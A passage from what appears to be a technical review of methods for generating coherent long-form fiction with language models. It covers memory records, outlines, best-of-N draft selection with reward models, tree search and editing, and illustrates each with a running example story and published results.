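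The system compares the draft with these lists and has the model rewrite any sentence that violates a listed condition. It checks sentences more thoroughly when the model seemed uncertain about their wording. A scene enters the memory only after it passes, so neither the whisper in Wilma's left ear nor the visit to the records office on Monday should become an established fact. This works only if the system has listed the right conditions and the check detects the conflict.

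The reported results look impressive but rest on very few stories. *ConWriter* used five prompts from each of the four ConStory-Bench tasks, or 20 stories per model at each length. The table shows the CEDs for a target of 3,000 words:

| Model | Single response | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | not tested | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
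| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

For GPT-5, that is a 78% reduction, but the individual task scores imply that the judge found only two contradictions in the 20 single-response stories and one in the 20 ConWriter stories. The evidence is better for DeepSeek, where the total fell from roughly ten to one. ConWriter's stories with GPT-5 were also much longer than requested, averaging about 5,200 words. This makes it harder to attribute the lower density to short stories, but it also means that the comparison is between stories of different lengths.

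These scores can't be compared with NSTAgent's because the judge and the counting rule were different. No study has yet compared ConWriter and NSTAgent on the same stories. A target of 3,000 words is also too short to show how well a memory works for a novel.

### A record gives no reason for the next event

Even a perfect record would not determine what should happen next. After section 3, Wilma's record shows that Rusk lied, that the cement still needs an explanation and that a confrontation is due. Wilma could go straight to Rusk's door, look for the stone before he can move it again, or find the unopened letter and drive to the coast to see her uncle. None of these contradicts the record, and the trip to the coast would only postpone the explanation and the confrontation.

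One event usually follows from another because a character has a reason to act. Wilma might decide not to confront Rusk because he would only deny everything and the council will want physical evidence, so she looks for old photographs of the orchard. A snapshot can record her goal as "prove that the boundary moved", but choosing the photographs over the letter takes a judgement about where the story is going. The list of promises gives some direction because it records what the reader has been led to expect, but it doesn't put the promises in order or explain how fulfilling one could lead to the next.

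In Wan and Chen's tests, much of that direction came from the outline, which was in every chapter prompt for both NSTAgent and the rolling summary. The results show that a record can help a model follow a plan with fewer contradictions. But Wan and Chen never ran NSTAgent without an outline, so the tests can't show whether a record would keep an unplanned story from drifting.

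## Planning: what an outline fixes and what it leaves loose

An outline supplies the direction that a record of past events lacks. It adds one term to the conditions under which the model writes each section. With $O$ for the outline, the formula for Wilma's story becomes

$$p(O,s_1,\dots,s_{10}\mid P,I)=p(O\mid P,I)\prod_{t=1}^{10}p(s_t\mid P,O,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},I)$$

The factor in front of the product is a new step, in which the model writes the outline before any prose. For Wilma's story, the result might be:

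1. Monday evening: Rusk comes to Wilma's door with wet cement on his boots.
2. He says he has been mending his henhouse step. In the hallway, he stops in front of an old photograph of the orchard.
3. Tuesday: Wilma finds the step cracked and dry, so she knows he lied.
4. She finds fresh cement around the boundary stone. The council clerk wants proof of where the stone used to stand.
5. Wednesday: she confronts Rusk, who says he only straightened it.
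6. She searches her late father's papers for a survey, finds none and asks her uncle for help.
7. Thursday night: in the van, her uncle mutters on her left side that the stone stood by the pear tree. She doesn't hear him.
8. Friday morning: he says it again to her face, and she remembers the photograph.
9. At eleven, she shows the council the photograph, with the stone beside the pear tree. The tree is still there.
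10. The council withdraws the strip from the noon auction, and Rusk has to move the stone back.

The model still writes the plan one token at a time, so line 1 may mention the cement before its purpose in the story is settled. But the whole plan is under 200 words, so if the photograph first comes up in line 9, the model or a person can add it to line 2 by changing a sentence. Once the prose exists, the same change means rewriting a finished section and checking everything after it.

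The outline also gives Wilma's deafness a part in the plot, so the model is less likely to drop it. A trip to the coast in section 4 would now conflict with a line in the prompt.

The outline leaves many details open, such as the clerk's name, the colour of the van and Rusk's age. The model invents these as it drafts, and section 8 can contradict section 4 on any of them. Wan and Chen make this point about fixed outlines in general: the plan can't keep later chapters consistent with a detail that first appears in the prose.

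### Re3: an outline against a rolling window

In Re3 (2022), Yang and colleagues compared planning with chained continuation, using GPT-3. Their system had the model add a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline to the premise. The system then wrote four passages for each outline point.

Before every passage, a program rebuilt the prompt from these parts:

- the parts of the premise, setting and character descriptions most relevant to the latest passage
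- the outline points already covered
- a short summary of recent passages
- the current outline point
- the full text of the preceding passage

Re3 left most of the earlier prose out of the prompt but always included the current point of the plan. It also generated several drafts of each passage, chose one, and edited it.

The baseline was a plain rolling window of the same size. Both systems wrote stories from 100 premises, and three crowd workers judged each pair:

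| Share of stories judged | Rolling window | Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent in plot | 45.7% | 60.0% |
| Relevant to the premise | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Interesting | 45.0% | 54.3% |

The differences in coherence and relevance were statistically significant, but the difference in interest was not. Training GPT-3 on passages from long human stories didn't close the gap. That version of the baseline scored 48.7% on coherence, against 60.0% for Re3 in the same comparison.

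Yang and colleagues tested how much the plan mattered by removing it while keeping the draft selection and editing. Without the plan, coherence fell from 63.3% to 46.7% and relevance fell from 63.7% to 50.7%.

The version without a plan also dropped the rebuilt prompt and went back to the rolling window, where the premise probably fell out after a few passages. Some of the 16.6 points may therefore come from keeping the premise in context, which a current model's context window does anyway. The experiment is good evidence that a plan and a prompt built around it helped GPT-3, but it provides little evidence of how much an outline adds when a current model has the premise and all ten sections in context.

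One of the printed stories, about Shannon and Jaxon, shows how an outline can bring a story back to its planned plot. The opening leaves out the time travel and makes Jaxon the boyfriend of Shannon's friend Hannah. The second outline point had Shannon and Jaxon fall in love while she looked for a way home, and the third had her discover that her father was alive in the nineteenth century. The program put each point into the prompt when its turn came, regardless of what the model had already written. Jaxon soon asks Shannon what she means by being from the future. Later she learns that her father is alive, and at the end she vanishes from the nineteenth century.

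An outline raises $r$, the chance in the simple model of recovery that an off-track story returns to its course, but it doesn't repair the sections already written. Shannon's story still has no scene where she travels back in time, and its opening still gives Jaxon to Hannah. Other Re3 stories never returned to a point they had missed, although they had only three points to cover.

### DOC: more detail and a controller

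With only three outline points for a story of 2,000 to 2,500 words, the model has to improvise about 750 words at a time. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) replaces the short list with a tree. The model splits each main point into smaller events and then splits those again. Line 9 of Wilma's outline might become "Wilma takes the photograph off the wall", "she finds the pear tree in it" and "she puts it on the clerk's desk". The events at the lowest level, called leaves, each come with a setting and a list of characters. The model drafts one leaf at a time, with the next leaf also in the prompt so that the draft can lead up to it.

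DOC doesn't rely on the prompt alone to keep the draft on the plan. A second, much smaller model, the controller, estimates how well the passage would match the current event if a particular token came next. The program combines the two models' opinions into a score for each candidate token $w$:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log p(w)+\lambda\log q(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the writing model's probability for the token, $q(w)$ is the controller's estimate of a match, and $\lambda$ is the strength of control. Suppose the next word is either "letter", with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.2$, or "photograph", with $p=0.4$ and $q=0.6$. The chance of "photograph" rises from 40% to 67% with $\lambda=1$, 86% with $\lambda=2$, and 98% with $\lambda=4$.

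The controller's strength starts at zero for each event and rises with each additional passage until the text covers the event. Its training data included passages that start on the right subject and then stray, and passages that start off the subject and then return to it, so that it would penalise text for straying and reward it for returning.

DOC and Re3 each wrote 20 stories with OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, and DOC's averaged roughly 3,500 words. Annotators compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words that covered the same main outline point. They judged 67.6% of DOC's passages to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.1% of Re3's. DOC also did better on relevance to the outline (65.3% against 37.1%) and on interest (60.1% against 39.4%). A system's percentages depend on which system it is compared with, so Re3's 45.1% doesn't mean its stories were worse than in its own test.

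The writing model often missed events in the more detailed plan. Annotators found 58.5% of leaf events in their own passage or an adjacent one with the controller, and 37.8% without it. Some of the missing events were vague or didn't fit their context, so the writing model didn't cause every omission.

In a smaller test on ten stories, removing either the detailed outline or the controller made the passages significantly less relevant to the main outline. Coherence also fell, but by too little to be conclusive with so few stories, so it is unclear which part of DOC made its plots more coherent.

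Yang and colleagues also let people edit the plans, in 20 trials. Each participant wrote a premise and had 15 minutes to edit the plan for each system. With Re3 they could edit only a short outline, while with DOC they edited each new level of the tree as it appeared.

| Question | Preferred DOC | Preferred Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage better followed your intent? | 80.0% | 17.3% |
| Which system gave you more control? | 80.0% | 5.0% |
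| Which was more helpful or intuitive? | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Which would you use again, if quality came first? | 75.0% | 15.0% |

Users' comments on the finished stories ranged from disappointed to pleased. A detailed outline seems to have been a good way to tell the system what they wanted, even when the prose disappointed them.

DOC's controller needs the writing model's token probabilities at every step. GPT-3's interface didn't provide these efficiently, so the experiments used OPT. Someone writing through a chat interface can only put the outline in the prompt and ask the model to follow it.

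### How a chapter escapes its plan

A model doesn't always follow the plan in its prompt, even when the plan has no logical flaws. In *The Tomato Festival* (2024), Dueifi and Eger took plots from Glaive, a planning program that only lets characters take actions that are possible and serve their goals. They had ChatGPT turn each step of a plot into a chapter, first with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4o.

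One of the plots was a bank robbery in the American West. In one GPT-4o version, the robbery happens in chapter 3 and the robbers escape by sea onto a pirate ship. By chapter 30, the hero is deciphering the inscriptions on a magical artefact. In another version, the plan has one character sell tomatoes to another. In the story, this grows into a festival with the local farmers, which falls between two chapters about a mysterious stranger.

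Dueifi and Eger attribute this to competition between two parts of the prompt, the full text of the previous chapter and a single sentence about the next one. After a chapter on a pirate ship, the most likely continuation is more pirates, even if the next chapter is meant to be about something else. The prompt for a new chapter also left out the rest of the plan, so the model had no information about where the robbery was supposed to lead. Some chapters ended with "The end" long before the last chapter.

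Wan and Chen include the whole outline and mark the current line, which at least removes that second problem. The prompt for section 4 of Wilma's story would then also contain the photograph and the auction.

Evidence from shorter stories suggests that the writing procedure can matter more than the plan. In *Agents' Room*, Huot and colleagues tried several combinations of planning and writing agents. When four agents planned the story and one wrote it, human raters did not rate the results very highly. The two best versions both used separate agents to write the parts of the story, and one of these had no planning agents. Huot and colleagues suspect that the single writer was too simple to make good use of the plan. Its stories were also under 1,000 words, compared with about 3,000 for the best versions. Stories this short have less room to drift, so a plan may matter less.

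### Fixed and changing outlines

Suppose Rusk turns out to be funny and frightened in section 5, and the model gives him a line suggesting that Wilma's father once asked him to move the stone. This could lead to a better story than the planned one. But if the outline is fixed, the model will still humiliate Rusk in section 10, as if he had never said the line.

Letting the model revise the outline as it drafts, the obvious remedy, makes the outline depend on the draft, so the outline can drift too. If the model revises it just after Wilma finds her uncle's unopened letter, the new ending may be a family reconciliation. Every later section could follow the new outline even if it drops the orchard storyline.

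DOME, the system with the knowledge graph, is designed to avoid both problems. In *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed rough outline of five stages, from exposition to resolution. The model plans the details of each stage only when it reaches that stage, using facts retrieved from the story so far. Human readers ranked stories by five systems, with 1 as the best rank. DOME's average rank for plot coherence was 1.44, compared with 2.43 for DOC and 2.53 for Re3.

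Removing the changing outline worsened DOME's average rank for plot coherence from 1.40 to 2.36 in a comparison of three versions. But the stories without it averaged 1,472 words, compared with 7,114 for the full system, and lost the five-stage structure. Readers may have been reacting to the shorter length or the missing structure. The full system needed about 200 model calls and four hours to write a 7,000-word story.

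In Wan and Chen's later tests with current models, DOME had a higher density of contradictions than the rolling summary, which worked from an outline frozen before drafting. Its stories also got lower scores for quality, out of 10:

| Writing model | DOME | Frozen outline, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0 | 9.2 |

DOME's sample was small and the systems also differ in their memory, so this comparison isn't a clean test of changing the outline during writing. But it does show that a simple system with a fixed outline can beat an elaborate one that plans as it writes.

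The best case for planning during drafting comes from *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces WriteHERE, a system for writing stories and reports. WriteHERE starts with the task of writing the story and splits it into smaller tasks, labeling each as either design, such as deciding how Rusk explains the cement, or writing. When a task is small enough, the system carries it out immediately, so later planning can take the result into account.

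Gemini 2.0 Flash compared 2,000-word stories by this system, two reduced versions of it and two other methods. In the statistical model behind the scores, the ratio of two scores gives the expected ratio of wins to losses:

| System | With GPT-4o | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| WriteHERE | 2.143 | 2.852 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made in one step | 1.100 | 0.918 |
| Agents' Room | 0.869 | 0.694 |
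| WriteHERE, no task labels | 0.717 | 0.512 |
| Single response | 0.270 | 0.025 |

With GPT-4o, the full system would thus win about twice as often as it lost against the version that planned everything in advance, and with Claude about three times as often. But the version without labels also planned during drafting, and it scored lower than the one that planned in advance, so planning during drafting helped only in combination with the labels.

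WriteHERE's advantage over Agents' Room may also depend on length. At 2,000 words, the judge rated the two about equal on more than half of the prompts, and WriteHERE's advantage grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words. A single language model made all these judgements, and the writing models date from 2024.

DOME and WriteHERE both set the large structure first and leave the details for later, but neither settles whether a model should be free to change the ending. In Wilma's story, the plan would fix the photograph, the auction and the last two lines, and leave the middle of the week open. Rusk could then become more sympathetic while the story kept its deadline. If a different ending would suit his new motive better, somebody would still have to decide whether to change the plan, and a model that has just written the scene might not be the best judge.

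### Repairing the plan before the draft

Another approach is to revise the plan heavily before writing, while it is still easy to change. PLOTTER, a script-writing system that Gu, Guo and colleagues presented in *Planning Beyond Text* (April 2026), represents the plan as a graph. Each event is a node, and a link between two events means that one causes, foreshadows or creates suspense about the other. A second graph holds the characters, with their goals, secrets and relationships.

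Three model-based critics look for problems in theme, character and plot, and an editor adds, removes or changes events and links. An ordinary program then checks every edit against two rules:

- **No circular causes.** Rusk can't move the stone because Wilma accused him if she accused him because he moved the stone.
- **No isolated events.** Every event needs a path from the beginning and a path to the ending.

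The letter from Wilma's uncle would fail the second check if it led nowhere. But a language model creates the links, so the model could make the letter pass by adding a weak link, such as the letter giving Wilma the courage to face the council. The program can verify that a link exists but not that it makes sense.

After up to three rounds of repairs, PLOTTER turns the graph into an ordered list of events and writes the script scene by scene. Gu and colleagues compared its scripts of about 10,000 words with those of other planning systems on 50 premises. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and it agreed closely with human raters in a separate check. For narrative quality, PLOTTER's wins and losses as percentages were:

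| PLOTTER against | Writing with GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan, then a script | 72–28 | 94–6 | 88–12 |
| Dramatron, an earlier script-writing system | 74–16 | 48–52 | 64–36 |
| DOC | 92–8 | 84–16 | 78–22 |

PLOTTER clearly beat DOC with all three models. With DeepSeek-R1 it did no better than Dramatron, so the advantage of a graph depends on the writing model and the method it is compared with. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the rounds of criticism, since none of the other methods applied the same criticism to an ordinary text outline.

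More rounds of revision didn't always improve the scripts. The variety of word pairs rose from 0.670 after one round to 0.793 after three, then fell to 0.640 after five. The number of scenes kept rising, and longer texts repeat more word pairs, which may explain some of the fall. But the share of problems that the editor could fix without breaking a rule also fell, from 96% with one round to 83% with five. A script cost $0.36 with one round and $1.68 with three.

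### Errors, uneven detail and too much control

An error in the outline can do more damage than an error in one section, because every later prompt includes the outline. Yang and colleagues saw this in DOC, where occasional mistakes in the detailed outline led to a series of mistakes in the draft. If Wilma's outline moved the auction to Saturday, all ten sections might use that day, and the story would contradict its premise but still get a perfect consistency score.

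A good outline doesn't guarantee a good story either. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) ranked seven methods by their outlines and by their finished texts, and found only a moderate correlation between the two rankings. The evidence is weak, since the methods extracted outlines from existing texts instead of inventing them, the same model wrote and judged, and only a handful of samples reached the writing stage. But the result is consistent with DOC, whose drafts left out many of the planned events.

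Uneven detail in an outline spoils the pacing. If each line becomes 1,000 words, "Wilma opens the gate" needs padding, while "Wilma searches three archives and wins over the council" becomes a summary. In *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues address this by always expanding the vaguest line next, instead of splitting every line the same number of times. To find that line, they trained a small model on summaries of chapters and of single paragraphs to estimate which of two descriptions is more concrete.

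Human readers found the resulting outlines more evenly paced than ordinary ones in 61.5% of comparisons for short outlines and 65.0% for long ones. The benefit was smaller in the stories themselves, where readers preferred the pacing of 57.2% of excerpts. But excerpts of about 1,000 tokens show little about the pace of a whole story. The small model also predicted human judgments poorly. It was right 90% of the time on its own test summaries but only 55% of the time on outline points that readers had marked as too vague.

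Pacing shouldn't always be even, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The eleven o'clock meeting with the council deserves more space than the visit to the henhouse, and a writer might pass over Wednesday in a sentence. An outline can allow for this by giving each section its own target length, as Wan and Chen's system does.

Holding the model tightly to its outline can also hurt the prose, which became narrower and more repetitive when Yang and colleagues increased the strength of DOC's controller. Even at the normal setting, annotators called 50.0% of passages interesting with the controller on and 58.8% with it off, although that difference could be chance. Judging by the formula, the prose narrows because a high enough $\lambda$ makes almost any sentence that mentions the photograph score higher than almost any sentence that doesn't. Section 9 would then certainly mention the photograph,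 probably in every paragraph, and might never have the clerk speak.

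## Regeneration: drafting a section several times and choosing one

Each draft of a section is a random sample, so some drafts depart from the outline even when it is in the prompt. In regeneration, a program requests several drafts of a section from the same prompt, scores them, and keeps the best one. Only that draft goes into the prompt for the next section. Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

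Suppose Wilma has just found the unopened letter from her uncle, and the model writes three drafts of section 4:

- **Draft A.** She drives to the coast to look for him.
- **Draft B.** She puts the letter in a drawer and goes to look at the boundary stone before dark.
- **Draft C.** She reads the letter twice, stares at her map and resolves to try harder tomorrow.

Keeping draft B changes the prompt for section 5 but leaves the model unchanged. On the latest page, Wilma kneels beside fresh cement, so the next events will most likely involve the stone.

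Choosing also changes the odds of each possible section. If $p(s)$ is the model's own probability of writing section $s$, and $F(s)$ is the chance that a random draft scores no higher than $s$, the probability of continuing from $s$ is very nearly

$$p_N(s)\approx N\,p(s)\,F(s)^{N-1}$$

When the highest-scoring of three drafts is kept, a section that outscores 90% of the model's drafts becomes 2.4 times as likely as it would be with a single draft. One that outscores only 10% becomes about 33 times less likely. With N drafts, no section can become more than N times as likely. If the old photograph appears in Wilma's hallway in one draft out of a thousand, choosing from three drafts raises that to three in a thousand at most. Asking for the photograph in the outline would work much better.

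### The chooser is the bottleneck

Suppose each draft has an 80% chance of being on track, independently of the other drafts and of earlier sections. If $a$ is the chance that the chooser picks an on-track draft when there is one, the chance that all ten sections are on track is

$$\left(a\,(1-0.2^N)\right)^{10}$$

| Method | One section on track | All ten on track |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 80.0% | 11% |
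| Three drafts, perfect chooser | 99.2% | 92% |
| Three drafts, chooser right 95% of the time | 94.2% | 55% |
| Three drafts, chooser right 90% of the time | 89.3% | 32% |
| Ten drafts, chooser right 90% of the time | 90.0% | 35% |

With three drafts, at least one is nearly always good, so most of the remaining failures come from choosing a bad one. Writing ten drafts per section instead of three raises the result only from 32% to 35%, whereas halving the chooser's error rate raises it to 55%. A chooser that is right 90% of the time is only modestly better than picking at random, which would succeed about 81% of the time when a good draft exists, because most drafts are on track.

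In the table, a story counts as failed after one off-track section, but regeneration can also help a story recover. If each draft has a 50% chance of returning to the boundary case, the chance that at least one of three does is 87.5%.

The assumption that drafts are independent is less realistic. Stories by the same model tend to share plots, so a letter that leads one draft to the coast may lead all three there. Suppose one section in ten sends every draft off track, while drafts of the other sections stay on track eight times in nine. A single draft still succeeds 80% of the time. With three drafts and a perfect chooser, the chance of ten good sections is 34%, compared with 92% if the drafts were independent.

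### Re3's two rankers

Re3, the GPT-3 system from 2022, used this method for every passage. Yang and colleagues typically had the model produce ten outputs per request and filtered out those with obvious faults, such as first-person narration or repeated sequences of five or more words. Two small models then ranked the rest.

The coherence ranker estimated whether a passage followed from the text before it. Its training data came from stories on a Reddit writing forum, cut into stretches of up to 1,000 tokens. The last 200 tokens or so of each stretch were the correct continuation, and a random passage from the same story or another story was the wrong one.

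The relevance ranker estimated whether a passage matched the current outline point. Yang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, each pairing a passage with a short summary of either that passage or a different one.

They then tested Re3 without this ranking step:

| Share of stories judged | Without ranking | Full Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| Coherent in plot | 42.3% | 56.0% |
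| Relevant to the premise | 42.7% | 63.3% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the losses were about as large as those from removing the plan. Part of the reason may be the quality of GPT-3's first attempts at a passage, which Yang and colleagues describe as often poor, even with the outline in the prompt. A current model writes fewer bad drafts, so choosing among several would probably help less.

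The coherence ranker also learned a rather easy distinction, because a random passage usually has the wrong people in the wrong place. Draft A has the right woman acting sensibly on the letter she has just found, so the ranker might well prefer it to draft B, in which she puts the letter away unread. The relevance ranker could correct this if the current outline point mentions the stone. Without an outline, a ranker that compares each draft only with the preceding page rewards the local fit that makes a story drift.

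### Reward models as choosers

A reward model is a model trained to score text the way people would. Developers mostly use them to train other models, but can also use them to choose between drafts.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions of them. To test it, they had a model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 first drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest score. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit.

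The choice clearly helped, but it helped more when the gap between scores was large. When two texts scored within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. If the top two drafts of a section have nearly equal scores, choosing between them this way is little better than choosing at random.

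The reward model was also less accurate on the comparisons needed to choose between drafts than on some others. It averaged 74.3% over five sets of pairs, but that average was raised by a score of 99.8% on a set comparing human writing with AI writing, a distinction that doesn't help when one model wrote all the drafts. On pairs of AI responses that members of the public had judged, it scored 51.0%, though those judgments may be noisy.

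For the benchmark LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the measure of preference. The best reward model agreed with readers 78% of the time, five percentage points more than the best general-purpose model. To test whether the reward models also worked on AI-written stories, the researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked people to compare the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. People preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time, a small advantage given that stories at opposite ends of the ranking should be the easiest to choose between.

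Suppose a program writes two drafts of each section and, when exactly one is on track, picks that one 78% of the time. The chance that all ten sections are on track rises from 11% to 31%. If the program picks correctly only 57% of the time, the chance rises only to 14%. Neither the 78% nor the 57% comes from judging whether a section served its story, so these results are only illustrations.

Readers' taste in short stories may be the wrong guide for choosing a section. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A chooser with that taste could pick a draft with a twist for every section of Wilma's story. Each twist would be a good ending for a 550-word piece, the average length in LitBench, but ten in a row would ruin the pacing.

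Scores also transfer poorly from one test to another. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built a benchmark of 1,133 premises, each with one preferred story and three others. Blind guessing would find the preferred story 25% of the time:

| Chooser | Preferred story found |
|---|---|
| StoryReward, trained by Xia and colleagues | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
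| The reward model from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | 24.0% |

The model that had chosen well between edited paragraphs was useless here. StoryReward's lead may partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark, because language models voted on most of the preferences before people checked them. Xia and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, in which people ranked 16 stories by the same model for each of about 100 premises. StoryReward's pick was worse than a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. It therefore chose better than its rivals, but the test doesn't measure how close its picks came to the top of the human ranking.

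A judge can prefer the better draft without being able to say what is wrong with the other. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could find the expressions that human readers had marked as faulty. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were correct, were below 20 out of 100. They scored above 40 at finding original expressions.

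*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found little sign, in very short fiction, that language models choose the most predictable draft, a habit that would make stories more alike. Assistant training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when judging.

Choosing between drafts of a section in a long story requires information about the rest of the story. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model that evaluates a continuation against character profiles, the earlier plot and an outline of the next segment. With that information, a chooser could reject a draft in which Wilma hears a whisper on her left, even if it is well written. But the paper uses the reward model's evaluations to train a story-writing model, not to choose between drafts of successive sections.

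Most of the other tests used only short, separate pieces. Chakrabarty and colleagues based their reward model on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, still uses LitBench's Reddit stories to test judges of creative writing. Re3 chose among drafts repeatedly within one story, but its stories were short.

The writing system in *MUSE* (2026) reviews each scene and sends some back for revision. Without these reviews and a final check of the whole story, its average scores on two quality measures fell from 88.0 to 86.6 and from 71.8 to 68.7. This is weak evidence about the effect of choosing between drafts, because the drops may also reflect the loss of the revisions and the final check.

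### Looking further ahead

A draft can look excellent and still cause a problem many sections later. Suppose that in one draft of section 2, Rusk stops in front of the old photograph and remarks that the pear tree came down in last winter's storm. It is a good line for him, and it contradicts nothing earlier in the story. But in section 9, Wilma needs the tree to be standing so that she can show the council where the stone was.

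A chooser with the full outline could catch the problem. Without the outline, the program would have to continue the story from each draft and score the continuations. Looking one section ahead means writing three continuations of each of three drafts, or twelve drafts before choosing. Over ten sections that comes to 111 drafts instead of 30, and looking one section ahead from section 2 still wouldn't show that the tree matters in section 9. Following every branch to the end would take 88,572 drafts.

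Tree search reduces the cost by spending more effort on promising branches. A common version, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly selects a branch, extends it, scores the result and adds that score to every earlier step on the branch. To select the next branch $u$, it looks for the highest value of

$$\frac{W(u)}{N(u)}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(u)}}$$

Here $N(u)$ is the number of visits to the branch, $W(u)$ is the total of its scores, and $c$ sets how much the search favors less-visited branches. Suppose the coast branch has averaged 0.7 over eight visits and the stone branch 0.6 over two. With $c=0.5$, their values are 1.08 and 1.36, so the program explores the stone branch next, despite its lower average.

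*COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025) applied this to plots of 32 bullet points written by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The search didn't score a plot until at least half of it was written, and the scorer became more accurate as the plot progressed. The best score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of search steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 improved it about as much as going from 1 to 10.

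Eight people compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring plots for four prompts, and 67% to 77% of their 30 judgments favored the highest-scoring one. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Materzok also warns that flaws in the scorer can let a search find plots that score well without being coherent. More searching gives the program more chances to find such a plot.

Searching over outlines takes less computation than searching over prose. In *BiT-MCTS* (Li, Zhang and Wan, 2026), each event in the search is a summary of 90 to 150 Chinese characters. The system generates the climax, searches forward for its consequences, and then searches backward for events that could lead to it. For Wilma's story, it would begin with the photograph on the council's table and work back to the photograph on her wall.

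A language model judge preferred the full system's stories to those from simpler searches. It chose them over stories from best-of-N selection in 69.5% of judgments and over those from beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial outlines at each step, in 65.5%. Human experts also ranked the system's stories first more often than those of two other story generators. The researchers list the amount of computation the search requires as a limitation.

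*LongDPO* (2025) searches over long passages, with up to 2,048 tokens and four alternatives at each step. It uses the search to collect better and worse continuations for training a model. The extra computation therefore happens before anyone asks for a story, but the trained model no longer compares alternatives as it writes.

### A person as the chooser

People can choose between drafts themselves, by retrying a request in a chat interface or by keeping several versions of a story open. *Narrative Studio* (2025) combines tree search with a visual interface for exploring branches. In such an interface, a writer could follow Wilma to the coast for a section, see that the boundary case has stalled, and return to the branch where she visits the stone.

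Retrying only after a bad draft produces far less text than always requesting three drafts. If 80% of drafts are on track and the writer always recognises them, each section takes 1.25 drafts on average, or 12.5 for a ten-section story instead of 30. The writer still has to read every draft closely enough to notice that the pear tree has fallen, which gets harder as versions multiply. After three versions of section 4, it is easy to forget which one contained the clerk's name.

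A writer can also change the plan to suit a draft. A program that checks drafts against the outline would reject a draft in which Wilma's uncle says her father sold the strip himself. A writer might keep the line, have Wilma hear it with her good ear, and work out a new ending.

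## Editing: correcting earlier text before continuing

A writer who rejects a draft of section 8 still has to continue from the same seven sections. Regeneration only affects what comes next, so a mistake in section 7 stays in the prompt, and a clue missing from section 2 stays missing. Editing changes text that is already part of the story. If someone corrects section 7, turning $s_7$ into $s_7'$, the model samples the next section from

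$$p(s_8\mid P,s_1,\dots,s_6,s_7',I)$$

In the van scene in section 7, Wilma plans to visit the records office on Monday, three days after the auction. If that stays, section 8 will probably begin on Monday, and the last sections will have to work around an auction that Wilma missed. The correction takes a few words:

> **Before:** She would go to the records office when it opened again on Monday, and she would not go angry.
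>
> **After:** She would go to the records office when it opened at nine, and she would not go angry.

This restores the deadline, with three hours to spare. It also removes an error the model might otherwise imitate, since self-conditioning depends on the errors still in the context.

Editing can also plant a clue once its payoff is known. Suppose the model wrote the story without an outline, and only in section 9 does an old photograph turn out to be the best proof of where the stone stood. Someone can now add the photograph to section 2:

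> **Before:** Rusk followed her down the hallway to the kitchen.
>
> **After:** Rusk followed her down the hallway, stopped for a moment at the old photograph of the orchard, and came on into the kitchen.

Regenerating section 2 might also produce a photograph, but unlike the edit, it would change the conversation about the cement, which later sections depend on. Even with the edit, sections 3 to 8 may not fit the new section 2, because the model wrote them from the old version. For example, if Wilma took down all the hallway pictures in section 5 to paint the walls, the correction has to account for that too.

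A correction only helps if it is included in the next prompt. If a person fixes a copy of the story in a word processor but continues in the old chat, the model still has the uncorrected text. Any summary or structured record based on the old text needs the same correction.

Editing therefore means finding a fault, deciding which passage should give way, and changing that passage without causing new faults.

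### Why comparing every pair of statements fails

A contradiction involves at least two statements, and $n$ statements form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If each section about Wilma establishes twenty details, ten sections contain 200 details and 19,900 pairs. Twenty sections contain 79,800 pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check.

A computer can make that many comparisons, but false alarms become a problem. A checker that wrongly flags one consistent pair in a thousand will raise about 20 false alarms over ten sections and 80 over twenty. If the ten-section story has five real contradictions and the checker finds them all, four out of five of its reports will be false alarms.

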